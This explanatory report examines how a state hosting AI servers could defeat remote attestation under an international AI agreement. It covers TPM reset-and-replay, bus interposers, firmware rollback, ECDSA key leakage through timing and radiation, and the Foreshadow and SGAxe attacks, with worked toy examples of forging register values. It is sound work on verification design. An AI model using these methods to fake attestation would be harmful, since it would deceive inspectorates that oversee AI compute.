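# Physical and side-channel attacks on TPMs and trusted execution environments by states

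## How a computer signs a record of what it ran

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to a distant party what software it has loaded. As the machine starts up, it takes a short fingerprint of each program and stores the fingerprints in protected hardware. On request, that hardware signs them with a private key that even the machine's owner should not be able to reach. *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1*, a specification from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind many of the field's standards, defines attestation as establishing that a device is authentic, has a known configuration and runs known software without unauthorised modifications. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article on AMD's version of the technique, describes an everyday use in which a customer rents a cloud machine and keeps the data on an encrypted disk. The customer's key server releases the disk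 key only after the machine has proved that nobody has altered its software.

Some proposals for international agreements on AI would rely on the same mechanism. For example, the host of a server in a data centre (the party that owns and physically controls it, here a state or a company acting with one) might promise to run a particular logging program that records every job the server does. The verifier, an inspectorate in another country, does not trust this promise and cannot watch the server in person. It receives a file over the network. What would that file have to contain for the verifier to have good reason to believe it?

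### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length. The common SHA-256 function gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches a given file's hash. In this field, a measurement is a hash that the machine takes of software or settings before it runs or applies them.

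A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly this message, but it doesn't show that the message is true.

A certificate is a signed statement about a key, for instance that a public key belongs to a particular chip. Another certificate can cover the key that signed it, and so on up a chain, until the verifier reaches a root key that it has to accept without further proof. For the hardware discussed here, that root key belongs to a manufacturer such as Intel or AMD. *RFC 9334*, a vendor-neutral architecture for attestation, distinguishes trustworthiness, which is a quality of the other system, from trust, which is a choice one makes about that system.

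### The TPM: a register that only moves forward

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip, or firmware acting as one, that stores keys and signs statements about the software a computer booted. It contains a set of platform configuration registers, or PCRs. Software cannot write a value of its choosing into them. It can only extend them:

PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

H is the hash function and || joins two strings end to end. A single register therefore reflects the whole history of what went into it, as a tutorial by tpm2-software (2020), a project that maintains open-source TPM tools, points out. Most registers return to their starting value only when the TPM itself resets.

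Suppose the server boots in three stages: firmware, operating system and logging program. Their measurements are m1, m2 and m3. The register starts at zero, and each stage measures the next before handing over control.

- Start: R0 = 000…0
- Firmware: R1 = H(R0 || m1)
- Operating system: R2 = H(R1 || m2)
- Logging program: R3 = H(R2 || m3)

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example replaces H with a toy function that multiplies the old value by 31, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits. The measurements are 412 for the firmware, 77 for the operating system and 650 for the logging program. The register starts at 0 and goes to 412, then to 849 (31 × 412 + 77 = 12,849), then to 969. If the host swaps in a doctored logging program whose measurement is 203, the register ends at 522 instead. Loading the operating system before the firmware would give 419.

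In the toy example, the host could repair the register afterwards. Extending 522 with 787 gives 16,969, which returns the register to 969. With SHA-256, nobody knows how to find such a number, and the register's security depends on this.

The host might instead try to corrupt an earlier stage, so that the operating system reports m3 while loading something else. But the firmware measured the operating system before starting it, so m2 would change. Corrupting the firmware would change m1. Nothing measures the first code that runs, which the standards call the root of trust for measurement. According to tpm2-software, whoever extends the register is simply trusted. Intel's Boot Guard, for example, fills this role with tamper-resistant code that takes the first measurements.

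The verifier can learn little from the final value alone, so the machine also keeps an event log that lists every measurement in order. The log is an ordinary file on the host's computer and needs no protection. The verifier runs the listed measurements through the formula, and if the result matches the value in the register, the log is complete and in the right order.

### Quotes, and the keys that sign them

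To read the register from abroad, the verifier sends the TPM a fresh random number and asks for a quote. The TPM signs a data structure containing that number, a hash of the selected registers, its firmware version, a clock value and a count of its resets. The verifier can reject a replay of an earlier quote because it won't contain the new random number.

Every structure that the TPM generates from its own state begins with a fixed marker. The TPM will not use its attestation key, the private key that signs quotes, to sign outside data that begins with the same marker. Someone with full administrator rights on the host therefore can't write a false quote and get the TPM to sign it.

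A certificate authority must still link the attestation key to a real chip. Each TPM has an endorsement key, which the manufacturer certifies and which can only decrypt, not sign. The authority encrypts a secret so that only this endorsement key can decrypt it, and ties the secret to one named attestation key. The TPM releases the secret only if it holds that attestation key. If the authority gets the correct secret back, it certifies the attestation key.

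The designers chose this indirect method to protect privacy. An owner can create new attestation keys at will, and a shop or bank that receives quotes need not learn which device sent them. An arms-control inspectorate, by contrast, needs to know which machine produced each quote, so it would presumably keep a list of endorsement keys and match every quote to one of them.

### Trusted execution environments

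A TPM records what the server loaded but does not detect or prevent later changes to that software. If an administrator alters the logging program in memory an hour after boot, the TPM's register stays the same.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program or a virtual machine from the computer's owner and can prove what was loaded. Three designs dominate on servers. Intel's SGX protects single programs, which Intel calls enclaves. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, including the operating system, so customers can move existing software into them with little change. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) lists the main features of TDX as encrypted processor state and memory, integrity protection and remote attestation. SEV-SNP has the same features.

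The software adversary is the hypervisor, the program a host uses to run many virtual machines on one server. Normally it can read and change everything inside them. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how AMD prevents this. The processor keeps a table with a 16-byte entry for every 4-kilobyte page of memory, which records the virtual machine that owns the page and the address where it belongs. If the hypervisor substitutes another page, the virtual machine has not approved the new entry, so the next access raises an exception and the virtual machine should shut down. According to Intel (2026), TDX marks each line of memory as protected or unprotected, and a read of protected memory from outside returns a fixed dummy pattern.

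Data are readable inside the processor package. An engine in the memory controller encrypts them before they reach the memory chips outside the processor, and the keys stay in hardware where the hypervisor can't read them. The encryption depends on the physical address, so the same data look different at different addresses but identical each time they are written to the same one. Attackers later used this repetition, a property of deterministic encryption, to obtain signing keys. In a doctoral thesis comparing all three designs, Wilke also criticizes the trend towards memory encryption without integrity or freshness, the guarantee that a read returns the latest version written rather than an old copy.

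The launch measurement works much like the TPM register. For each memory page added to a new virtual machine, AMD's hardware hashes together the previous digest, a hash of the page's contents, and the page's address, type and access permissions. In a typical setup, the final digest covers the firmware, the operating system's kernel, its initial files, its command line and the processor's starting state. It doesn't cover what the virtual machine later loads from a disk or a network. A careful designer therefore puts the logging program into the launch image, or has the measured kernel check a hash of the disk.

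Gaps in the measurement can defeat attestation even when the cryptography is sound. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, reports that the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized incomplete measurement in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI service. A feature flag or environment variable outside the measurement can change what a program does while its hash still matches the expected value. The verifier also has to compute the expected digest in advance, which requires a build that is identical to the last byte, and a single timestamp in a binary prevents that.

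### Who signs for AMD and who signs for Intel

On AMD's chips, the AMD Secure Processor signs the report (the equivalent of a TPM's quote). It is a small, separate processor on the same piece of silicon as the main cores, and it starts before they do. A virtual machine requests the report and can include 64 bytes of its own data, such as the verifier's random number or the hash of a key for an encrypted connection. The report is about a kilobyte long.

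A key called the VCEK signs the report. The Secure Processor derives it with a one-way function from secrets that AMD fused into that particular chip and the version numbers of the firmware it is running. A firmware update therefore produces a new VCEK, which a thief can't calculate from the old one alone. When researchers find a flaw, AMD can ship a fix and verifiers can reject every report signed with the old version's key. An intermediate AMD key certifies the VCEK, and AMD's root key certifies the intermediate key. The certificates come from an online service that AMD has tied into its manufacturing so that, according to *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, it certifies only authentic parts.

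Asad and colleagues also describe substitute keys for cloud companies that would rather not reveal which chip signed a report. AMD keeps the seeds for these keys, and the cloud company loads the keys into its machines. This arrangement is awkward for a treaty because the verifier could no longer tell two servers apart by their reports, and because the seeds exist outside the chip.

Intel splits this work between the processor and SGX enclaves. The processor produces a local report with an authentication code that nothing outside that processor can check. The Quoting Enclave, a small SGX program that Intel wrote and signed, checks the report and signs it with an attestation key to produce a quote. A companion enclave certifies the attestation key with the chip-specific Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which the processor derives from its own secrets and the version of its security-critical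 components. Intel issues each PCK a certificate that chains up to Intel's root. TDX quotes also pass through a Quoting Enclave, so the protection of a whole virtual machine on an Intel server still depends on SGX keeping the attestation key secret. An enclave's working memory is stored, encrypted, in ordinary memory chips, whereas AMD's design keeps the signing key in the Secure Processor.

The verifier reads the chip's identity and firmware version from the report, fetches the certificates, traces them to its own stored copy of the manufacturer's root key, and checks the signature. It then checks that the digest, random number and settings match what it expected, and that the firmware meets the minimum version. A report that passes identifies the software that the chip loaded, but it can't show that the software is free of bugs or that nobody has broken into it since.

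### What the manufacturers exclude

Those guarantees are meant to cover attacks by software. Both manufacturers write that physical access to the running machine is a different case. Intel's 2026 paper describes what its memory protection achieves in a "logical" mode, which relies on access rules, and a "cryptographic" mode, which adds a check value to each line of memory.

| Protection of memory | Against software, both modes | Against physical attack, logical mode | Against physical attack, cryptographic mode |
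|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Integrity | Yes | No | Partial |
| Anti-replay | Yes | No | No |

"Partial" confidentiality here means that the encryption holds against somebody who sees the encrypted data once, such as a thief who pulls the memory out of a server, but not against somebody who watches the data change.

In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that does that. It targets the current generation of server memory with an interposer, a device placed between two components to read or alter the signals between them. Intel replied in its own *TEE.fail* (2025) that the work did not change its earlier statement, which had put such attacks out of scope. On the same day AMD published bulletin SB-3040, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). AMD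 plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP, and it refers readers to the threat model it published when it introduced the design.

AMD (2020) wrote that its technology could block some attacks on memory chips removed from the machine, but excluded "on-line DRAM integrity attacks", meaning interference with the memory bus while the virtual machine runs. TEE.fail only observes the bus, so the 2025 bulletin applies the exclusion more broadly than the 2020 wording requires. AMD justified the exclusion in the white paper by saying that such attacks were very complex and needed a lot of local access and resources. That judgement is now harder to defend, since eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* put the tools for an earlier attack from the same line of research at roughly $1,000.

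The line isn't entirely fixed. AMD used the same exclusion in AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a bulletin on attacks that make two addresses lead to the same piece of memory. Yet Asad and colleagues note that current AMD firmware looks for such aliases at boot and states in the attestation report whether it completed the check. They also list voltage glitching, the opening of chip packages and most side channels among the things outside the threat model. (A side channel is information that leaks through timing, power, radiation or shared hardware.)

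The exclusion is defensible for a commercial cloud. According to Asad and colleagues, the customer doesn't trust the cloud company as operator of the hypervisor but does trust it not to attack the chips in its building. Locked cages and cameras deter rogue technicians, and a large provider has a reputation to lose. Under a treaty, however, the host owns the cages and cameras, and the technician may be acting on orders. Gloria Z therefore puts physical attacks, side channels and collusion by the manufacturer within scope for an international agreement, and considers extracting keys from the memory bus relatively easy in that setting. I see no good answer to this in the manufacturers' documents, which were not written for such an adversary.

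### Three ways to a false statement with a valid signature

A verifier can carry out every check correctly and still accept a false record. The host has three ways to bring that about.

The host can feed false measurements to a genuine signer without stealing its keys. A TPM extends its register with any digest it receives and cannot compare that digest with the code that later runs. An attacker who controls the first code to run, or the connection between the processor and the TPM, can send the expected digests m1, m2 and m3 in the right order while the server boots something else. The equivalent attack on a TEE changes protected memory, or the stored digest itself, without triggering the processor's checks. The resulting quote comes from a real chip and contains the verifier's random number. The host has to maintain the deception on each machine it wants to misreport.

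An attacker can extract the signing key and then use any laptop to sign a quote for any measurement, without protected hardware, until the verifier stops accepting the key. A stolen VCEK stops being useful once verifiers require newer firmware, but an attacker with the chip secret from which it is derived can derive the key for every firmware version. Asad and colleagues cite a case in which researchers extracted that secret from first-generation SEV-SNP chips using only software, by exploiting a chain of firmware flaws.

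The host can also generate a key pair on an ordinary computer and have the manufacturer falsely certify that the key belongs to a genuine chip. Gloria Z observes that anyone able to certify a key can in principle produce valid reports for arbitrary measurements without possessing the chip. A corrupt insider could do this, as could someone who stole the manufacturer's signing key. A government with legal power over the manufacturer might do it by ordering the manufacturer to certify the key, without needing a laboratory.

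## Listening to and resetting a TPM over its bus

Many computers carry the TPM as a separate chip, either on the motherboard or on a small plug-in card. Manufacturers harden the chip against probing, and reading secrets out of its silicon requires a laboratory. They have done much less to protect the wires between the chip and the processor, which carry every measurement to the TPM and every quote and released key back.

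The wires form one of three standard buses, LPC, SPI or I2C, all of which are slow. SCRT's *TPM sniffing* (2021) puts the usual clock rate at around 25 megahertz, roughly a hundredth of the rate on a modern server's memory bus. This doesn't slow the computer, because a TPM exchanges very little data, but it lets cheap equipment record the signal. Nurmi (2020), a researcher at the security company WithSecure, points out that the traffic is also unencrypted by default.

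### What a listener gets

In 2005 Kursawe, Schellekens and Preneel reported in *Analyzing trusted platform communication* that they had connected a logic analyser, which records digital signals, to the TPM of an IBM desktop and watched the firmware send its measurements to the registers as the machine started. Unusually, they treated the machine's owner as the attacker, since in some applications the owner "has an interest in lying". They only listened, but predicted three active attacks, in which an attacker might falsely signal to the TPM that the computer was restarting, cut the TPM off during the boot, or change the measurements on their way to it.

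Later attacks on the bus mostly sought disk keys. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, normally seals its key with the TPM, which releases the key only if its registers hold the values expected after an approved boot. The key then crosses the bus unencrypted. Pulse Security's *Extracting BitLocker keys from a TPM* (2019) describes capturing the key with a programmable logic board that cost about NZ$40. One of the two machines tested had a TPM 2.0, which can encrypt its traffic, but Windows did not use this feature. Microsoft replied that it already knew of the behaviour and planned no further action, and it advised worried customers to require a PIN at startup.

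Nurmi did the same over SPI on a Dell laptop and recorded the signals in less than a minute. In 2024 a hardware researcher known as stacksmashing recovered a BitLocker key in 43 seconds with a Raspberry Pi Pico, a hobbyist's board. The Pico costs $5, according to Security Innovation, which had used an analyser costing about $1,500 for such work.

Listening to the bus doesn't reveal the TPM's attestation key, because the TPM signs internally and only the finished signature crosses the bus. Extracting that key takes other methods, such as the timing measurements behind the TPM-Fail attack. Listening can reveal a disk key, but that doesn't help a host state that already owns the disk. It does help the host when the machine holds someone else's secret. For example, an inspectorate's logging program might sign each log entry with its own key, which the TPM releases only after an approved boot.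 A host that captures this key once as it crosses the bus can then sign any log entries it likes. The designer can prevent this by keeping the key inside the TPM and having the TPM sign the entries, but that works only if the TPM's registers accurately record the boot.

### A quote for a boot that never happened

Kauer's 2007 paper *OSLO*, from the Technical University of Dresden, points out that the chain of measurements also depends on a rule that nobody may reset the registers without handing control of the computer to trusted code.

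This rule doesn't hold for a separate TPM, because the chip has its own reset signal. Kauer reset TPMs on plug-in cards while the computer kept running, and the registers returned to their starting values. In 2004 Kauer's group had already found an older TPM that software alone could reset. Anyone who can reset a TPM while the computer runs can then produce any register value, and a remote party can't tell it from a genuine one.

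For example, an approved boot left the toy register from the previous section at 969. The host now wants the register to hold that value while running the doctored logging program.

| What happens | Measurement sent to the TPM | Register afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|
| The computer starts | none | 0 |
| The approved firmware runs | 412 | 412 |
| The approved operating system loads | 77 | 849 |
| The doctored logging program loads | 203 | 522 |
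| The host resets the TPM alone | none | 0 |
| The host's software sends the firmware's measurement | 412 | 412 |
| It sends the operating system's measurement | 77 | 849 |
| It sends the approved logging program's measurement | 650 | 969 |

The inspectorate sends a random number, say 5831, and the TPM signs a quote containing that number and the register value, 969. The host attaches the event log of an approved boot. The signature is genuine, the certificate leads back to the manufacturer, the random number is fresh and the log reproduces the register value, even though the doctored program has been running the whole time.

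The one remaining trace is that the reset count in the quote rises by two, although the computer started only once. But the inspectorate relies solely on the host to report how often a server restarted, so the host can report an extra reboot. A limit on restarts would make repeated use of the trick easier to notice.

Sparks's undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth College, *A Security Assessment of Trusted Platform Modules* (2007), reproduced Kauer's reset and described the complete attack. The attacker records an approved boot, swaps in a disk with a different operating system, starts the machine, resets the TPM and sends it the recording. Sparks showed that a freshly reset TPM accepts arbitrary measurements, but relied on Kursawe and colleagues for the recording step and did not run the whole sequence.

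Others have since carried out the reset attack on ordinary computers. birb007 (2024), a security researcher working with Máté Kukri, used a Dell desktop and a short program that fed the event log of a normal boot back into the TPM. On an AMD motherboard, the reset also restarted the processor, which blocked the easy version of the attack but left more invasive ones possible. Werling, Zahin and Seifert (2025), in *Not Discrete Enough*, succeeded on both machines they tried. The attack took about ten minutes, and they estimated that it cost much less than bus sniffing. Because they had booted Linux instead of Windows, one entry in their log was wrong for BitLocker, and they calculated the right one. A host under a treaty would have less to work out, because it would already know the measurements of the agreed software.

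On some machines, an attacker can reset the TPM without touching the hardware. Han, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *A Bad Dream*, reset and forged the registers through the computer's power management. In the version that birb007 tested, the TPM loses power while the computer sleeps and wakes with empty registers. This still worked on an older Intel machine, but newer firmware filled most of the important registers with marker values after an irregular sleep. *TPM GPIO fail* (dotat.at, June 2024) showed that a mistake in the computer maker's firmware can let the operating system set a separate TPM's registers to arbitrary values. Such a flaw matters more to a host with ten thousand servers than to a laptop thief, because software can repeat the attack on every machine with almost no extra effort.

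These demonstrations mostly ended with an unlocked disk. Forging a quote to deceive a remote verifier would be a small further step, because the TPM uses the same registers whether it releases a key or signs a quote, and birb007 concludes that the hardware reset defeats remote attestation by separate TPMs. The test machines were desktops and laptops, so the ten-minute figure may not apply to a data-centre server.

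### Changing the measurements in transit

An attacker who places an interposer between the processor and the TPM doesn't need to reset the TPM. Winter and Dietrich's *A hijacker's guide to communication interfaces of the trusted platform module* had shown that an attacker could manipulate traffic on the LPC bus. Boone, at the security company NCC Group, then built an open-source device that does this, described in *TPM Genie* (2018). The device intercepts the command that extends a register and replaces the measurement inside. In the toy example, the processor sends 203, the device changes it to 650, and the register reaches 969 on the first attempt, without a second reset that would need explaining.

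Boone's prototype worked only on I2C, the simplest of the three buses, and Boone expected that SPI and LPC might need faster hardware. That need is now less of an obstacle. In *Hello Again*, Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026) built an SPI interposer around a microcontroller that costs about $5 and can take over the line within a few dozen nanoseconds. They placed it in front of a different chip, but the engineering problem is much the same.

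Boone estimates that a practised attacker could fit an interposer in seconds if the TPM is on a plug-in card. Boone's scenarios include a rogue employee in a data centre and an agency that intercepts computers during delivery. A host state needs neither a rogue employee nor an interception, because its own technicians can take their time installing the interposer during maintenance.

TPM Genie also controlled the random numbers that the computer requested from its TPM. If a logging program made its keys from those numbers, the host could predict the keys. Boone's team also found more than 30 memory-handling errors in the software that reads the TPM's replies, in the Linux kernel and several boot loaders. An interposer could use such an error to take over a computer after it had booted and measured the approved software, so even an accurate quote would soon be out of date. Boone demonstrated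 only a crash of Linux, and the Linux developers fixed the errors found in the kernel.

### Encrypted sessions and reset checks

A TPM can counter these attacks by opening a session in which both sides encrypt sensitive data and attach an authentication code to each message. A listener then learns nothing useful, and an interposer can't change a measurement without detection. In 2018, however, the standard made sessions optional for the commands that extend registers and supply random numbers. Where sessions were optional, the developers whose code Boone surveyed had generally left them out.

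Setting up the session is also vulnerable, because the processor has to get a public key from the TPM over the same wires, and an interposer can substitute its own. The processor can detect the substitution by checking the key against the manufacturer's certificate, but Boone found no driver that did.

Software can fix both problems and still be vulnerable to a reset attack. A program running on the processor replays the measurements, and birb007 notes that this program can open its own valid encrypted session. Kursawe and colleagues warned in 2005 that an encrypted channel would not stop a faked restart. Werling and colleagues tested the reset attack in 2025 and rated bus encryption as ineffective against it.

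Linux developers therefore looked for a way to detect the reset. *Documenting the proposal for TPM 2.0 security* (2018) named both substitution and reset followed by replay as serious attacks. The remedy, described in the Linux kernel documentation's *TPM Security* page, uses a random seed inside the TPM that changes at every reset. The kernel ties its sessions to a key derived from that seed, so they all fail if somebody resets the chip. An interposer could still substitute the first key, and the kernel leaves the full certificate check to software that runs later.

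In an exchange on the Keyrings Archive mirror, a copy of a kernel mailing list, one developer called this design an "extremely bad idea" and another defended it as the only way to detect resets. The design protects an honest owner from an intruder, but an inspectorate can't rely on it. The kernel that detects the reset runs on the host's computer, and a host that has doctored the operating system can remove the check.

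As a defence, Kauer proposed letting the processor begin a new chain of measurements after the computer has started. A special instruction clears one reserved register, measures a small loader and runs it. If someone resets the TPM alone, that register takes a different starting value, from which the host can't reach the approved result. This defeats the replay in the table above. But the processor sends the TPM a special signal for this instruction over the same unprotected bus, and Sparks argues that a device able to send arbitrary signals there could imitate it. Sparks designed a board to do so but ran out of time to make it work. To get around the defence, the host would have to build an interposer, which is a modest extra expense for a state.

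The Trusted Computing Group, the industry's standards body, also acknowledges the replay problem. Its *CPU to TPM Bus Protection Guidance* (2023) describes an attacker who moves a TPM to another computer and recreates its register values from the event log. It proposes giving each computer a secret that only trusted software can read, which the firmware mixes into the TPM's storage at every start. A TPM moved to another computer then will not release its sealed keys. The guidance covers sealed keys but not quotes, and its central assumption, that only trusted software can read the secret, is doubtful when the host controls the firmware.

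The same scenario weakens an inspectorate's list of endorsement keys, because the list identifies TPM chips and not the servers they are installed in. A host could put a listed TPM into a cheap desktop that runs the approved software and submit the TPM's quotes as though they came from the server.

### TPMs inside the processor

Many recent computers have no separate TPM. A security core in the processor runs firmware that does the same job, so the measurements never cross an exposed bus. Nobody can reset this TPM from outside without resetting the processor too. Werling and colleagues, in their 2025 work, and birb007 both recommend built-in TPMs for this reason. Built-in TPMs are an improvement against the attacks in this section, but they have their own weaknesses. The faulTPM attack, for example, used voltage glitches to extract the secrets of AMD's version.

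A built-in TPM also lacks private long-term memory. It stores its state, encrypted and authenticated, in the flash chip that holds the computer's firmware. The host can't read or alter that data, but it can copy it and later write the old copy back. To prevent this, some flash chips contain counters that can only go up. The processor compares the counter with a number inside the stored state and rejects the state if they disagree.

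In November 2026 Werling and colleagues published *Hello Again*, the first public security analysis of these counters in commercial PCs. They wrote an old copy of the flash back to each of nine PCs made between 2015 and 2025. Seven detected the old copy, but two AMD desktops, which had no such counters, accepted it.

An interposer defeated the counters on both machines the researchers tested. On an HP laptop, the AMD processor sent the flash chip a command to raise the counter but never read the new value back, so the interposer could block the command and report success. On a Framework laptop with an Intel processor, the researchers extracted the key that authenticates the counter from the Winbond flash chip in about a second by disturbing the chip's supply voltage. The processor used the same key at every start, so they had to extract it only once.

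The researchers used the rollback to erase the TPM's record of failed PIN attempts. They measured the guessing speed in runs of 236 attempts and used it to calculate worst-case times. Guessing a four-digit Windows login PIN would take up to 40 hours instead of 69 days, and a six-digit BitLocker PIN up to 20 days instead of 19 years. They write that AMD could probably fix its TPM with a firmware update, but that Winbond's needs new hardware. None of the companies they informed has committed to fixing the underlying flaws. Microsoft has raised its recommended minimum login PIN to six digits.

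The study does not demonstrate a forged quote. The measurement registers reset at each boot, so restoring an old copy of the stored state does not put false values in them, and the attestation key stays secret. The danger for an inspectorate is in anything that relies on the TPM's stored state being current. For instance, a logging program might keep a running count of its entries in the TPM, so that deleting an entry would leave a gap. On a machine with these flaws, the host could presumably restore last month's log and last month's count together, and the two would match.

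## Keys leaked through timing, radiation and processor caches

None of the attacks described so far obtained a TPM's attestation key. But the chip computes with that key whenever it signs a quote, and the computation takes time, draws power and emits radio waves. In a processor, such a computation also moves data through caches that other programs share. Researchers have used such side channels to recover signing keys from TPMs and Intel's processors. A host is well placed to do the same, because it can request as many signatures as it likes and measure each one undisturbed.

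### How one leaked number reveals the key

Many TPMs, and the current attestation systems of Intel and AMD, sign with the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA). The private key is a number, d. For each signature the chip picks a fresh secret number, k, and derives a public number, r, from it. If h is the hash of the message, the chip then computes

s = k^-1(h + r·d) mod n

Here n is a fixed public number, and "mod n" means keeping only the remainder after division by n. The inverse k^-1 is the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by k. The signature consists of r and s, and anyone who has the message can compute h, so only d and k are unknown. As Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, points out, someone who learns k can solve for the private key:

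d = (s·k − h)·r^-1 mod n

In a toy case, let n = 23, d = 7, k = 5, r = 3 and h = 10. (On a real curve r follows from k, but here it is chosen for convenience.) The inverse of 5 modulo 23 is 14, because 5 × 14 = 70 = 3 × 23 + 1. Then h + dr = 10 + 21 = 31, which leaves 8 when divided by 23, and 14 × 8 = 112 leaves 20, so s = 20.

An attacker who knows that k was 5 computes 20 × 5 − 10 = 90, which leaves a remainder of 21 when divided by 23. The inverse of 3 modulo 23 is 8, and 21 × 8 = 168 leaves a remainder of 7, which is the private key.

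An attacker can also recover d from partial knowledge of k, if they have it for many signatures. Each signature ties k to d, so any guess at d implies a value of k for every signature. Suppose the chip finishes slightly sooner when k is small, and the attacker can tell from the timing of two signatures that k was below 8 both times. The first is the signature above, and the second has h = 3, r = 9 and s = 22. The first signature alone narrows d to the seven values in this table.

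| Guess at d | k implied by the first signature | k implied by the second signature |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 7 | 21 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 | 17 |
| 9 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 2 | 22 |
| 11 | 1 | 13 |

Only d = 7 makes both values small. A real d has 256 bits or more, so attackers can't try every possible value. Instead they use lattice reduction, a mathematical technique that finds the d that makes all the implied k values small. Knowing a few bits of k from each of several signatures can be enough.

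### Timing and radiation from certified chips

In *TPM-FAIL* (2019), Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues measured how long TPMs in ordinary computers took to produce signatures. They recovered the private key from Intel's firmware TPM in less than two minutes, using about 1,300 signatures. For a separate TPM chip from STMicroelectronics, they needed fewer than 40,000. That chip was certified under Common Criteria, an international scheme in which accredited laboratories test security products.

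The researchers also recovered a key over a network by timing 45,000 logins to a server that kept the key in a TPM. A host with local access has an easier job. If the attestation key uses ECDSA, the host could presumably time its own quotes without extra equipment. Intel released a firmware update for its TPM in the month the attack became public.

Electromagnetic radiation can reveal more per signature than timing does. Roche, at the French security company NinjaLab, studied the signing code that Infineon supplies with its security chips. This code finds the inverse of k with the extended Euclidean algorithm, a series of divisions whose durations depend on the numbers involved. A probe held just above the chip's package can pick up these durations. As a safeguard, Infineon had the chip first multiply k by a random number, so that the probe records only the product. But Roche found that the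 random number has just 32 bits, which leaves about four billion possibilities, few enough for a computer to search.

Roche had to reconstruct Infineon's code from the chip's radiation, which took two years with long pauses. A cheap smartcard with a similar chip helped, because Roche could load known keys into it and compare the recordings. Now that the method has been worked out, an attacker needs only a few minutes with the device and about 24 hours of computing afterwards. Roche expects better software to cut the computing time to less than an hour. The equipment cost about €10,000. Roche also used a more expensive oscilloscope, which added about €30,000, but is confident that the cheaper one would have been enough. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security company NCC Group has since reproduced the attack.

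Roche extracted keys from the smartcard and from a YubiKey, a USB token for logging in to websites. Roche recorded an Infineon TPM only while it checked signatures, and saw signs of the same leak but did not extract a key. Roche nevertheless counts Infineon's TPMs as affected, which Infineon neither confirmed nor denied. A host would therefore still need to do some research to extract a TPM's key, though Roche has already published the hardest part.

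The flaw survived for 14 years and about 80 certification evaluations, so an inspectorate should not put much weight on a certificate when it chooses a TPM. It should instead avoid ECDSA on these chips where it can, as Roche advises for products that nobody can patch. TPMs can also sign with RSA, an older algorithm that doesn't use k, although Roche leaves open whether the same leak affects the generation of RSA keys.

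### Foreshadow and SGAxe

An SGX enclave runs on the same processor cores as the host's own programs, which gives attackers another way to reach a key. While a modern core is still checking whether an instruction may read some piece of memory, it starts on the instructions that follow. If the check fails, the core discards their results. Researchers call this discarded work transient execution. It can leave a trace because the core doesn't remove data that the discarded instructions have already brought into the cache, a small fast memory inside the processor.

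An attacker can use the trace to read secret data. The attacker's program sets aside 256 slots of ordinary memory, one for each value a byte can have, and clears them from the cache. It then tries to read a forbidden byte and, before the core blocks the read, uses the byte's value to choose which slot to load. If the byte is 77, slot 77 enters the cache. The program times a read of every slot, finds that slot 77 loads much faster than the others, and moves on to the next byte.

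Intel's design blocked Meltdown, the first version of this attack, by returning a dummy value for forbidden reads of enclave memory. Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2019) explain in *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* that the host can get around this by marking the enclave's memory as absent, which makes the core stop at an earlier check, before it substitutes the dummy value. The transient instructions then receive whatever the core's nearest cache holds for that address. Foreshadow works even if the enclave's code has no bugs and the enclave isn't running. The earlier *SgxPectre Attacks* (2018) also extracted attestation keys from Intel's enclaves, but needed certain patterns in the enclave's code.

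In *Foreshadow*, Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018) used the method on the Quoting Enclave, the Intel program that signs SGX quotes. The enclave kept its attestation key on the host's disk, encrypted with a "sealing" key that only it should be able to obtain. The researchers read the sealing key through the cache, decrypted the attestation key and signed quotes for nonexistent enclaves. Intel's attestation service approved these quotes. According to the researchers' website, the forged quotes convinced a remote party that a genuine enclave was running when the code was outside SGX and under the researchers' complete control.

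Intel responded with new microcode (low-level processor code that Intel can update) and revoked the stolen keys. Two years later, van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues (2020), in *CacheOut*, obtained attestation keys again, from a fully updated machine that Intel rated as trusted, using an attack they called SGAxe. After earlier leaks, Intel had advised operating systems to overwrite certain small buffers inside the core. The researchers waited until the operating system had done so, then pushed the victim's data out of the cache into one of these buffers and read it. To show what a stolen key can do, they set up a Twitter account that would sign a quote for anyone who messaged it, even someone without an SGX machine.

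A privacy feature made both attacks worse. Intel's attestation system at the time could hide which machine had signed a quote, so a single stolen key could sign quotes for any number of nonexistent machines. Van Bulck and colleagues write that the keys they extracted affect millions of devices. The newer system, in which the chip-specific PCK certifies each attestation key, limits the damage. A host that steals one key can forge quotes for only one machine and must repeat the theft for each additional machine, though software makes this easy.

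### How slowly deployed systems recovered

Recovery from SGAxe required Intel to send microcode to computer makers, the makers to build it into BIOS updates, and owners to install them. Intel then had to invalidate all the old attestation keys. According to The Hacker News (2020), Intel had issued the fix for the underlying leak to computer makers in January, about five months before the researchers published SGAxe.

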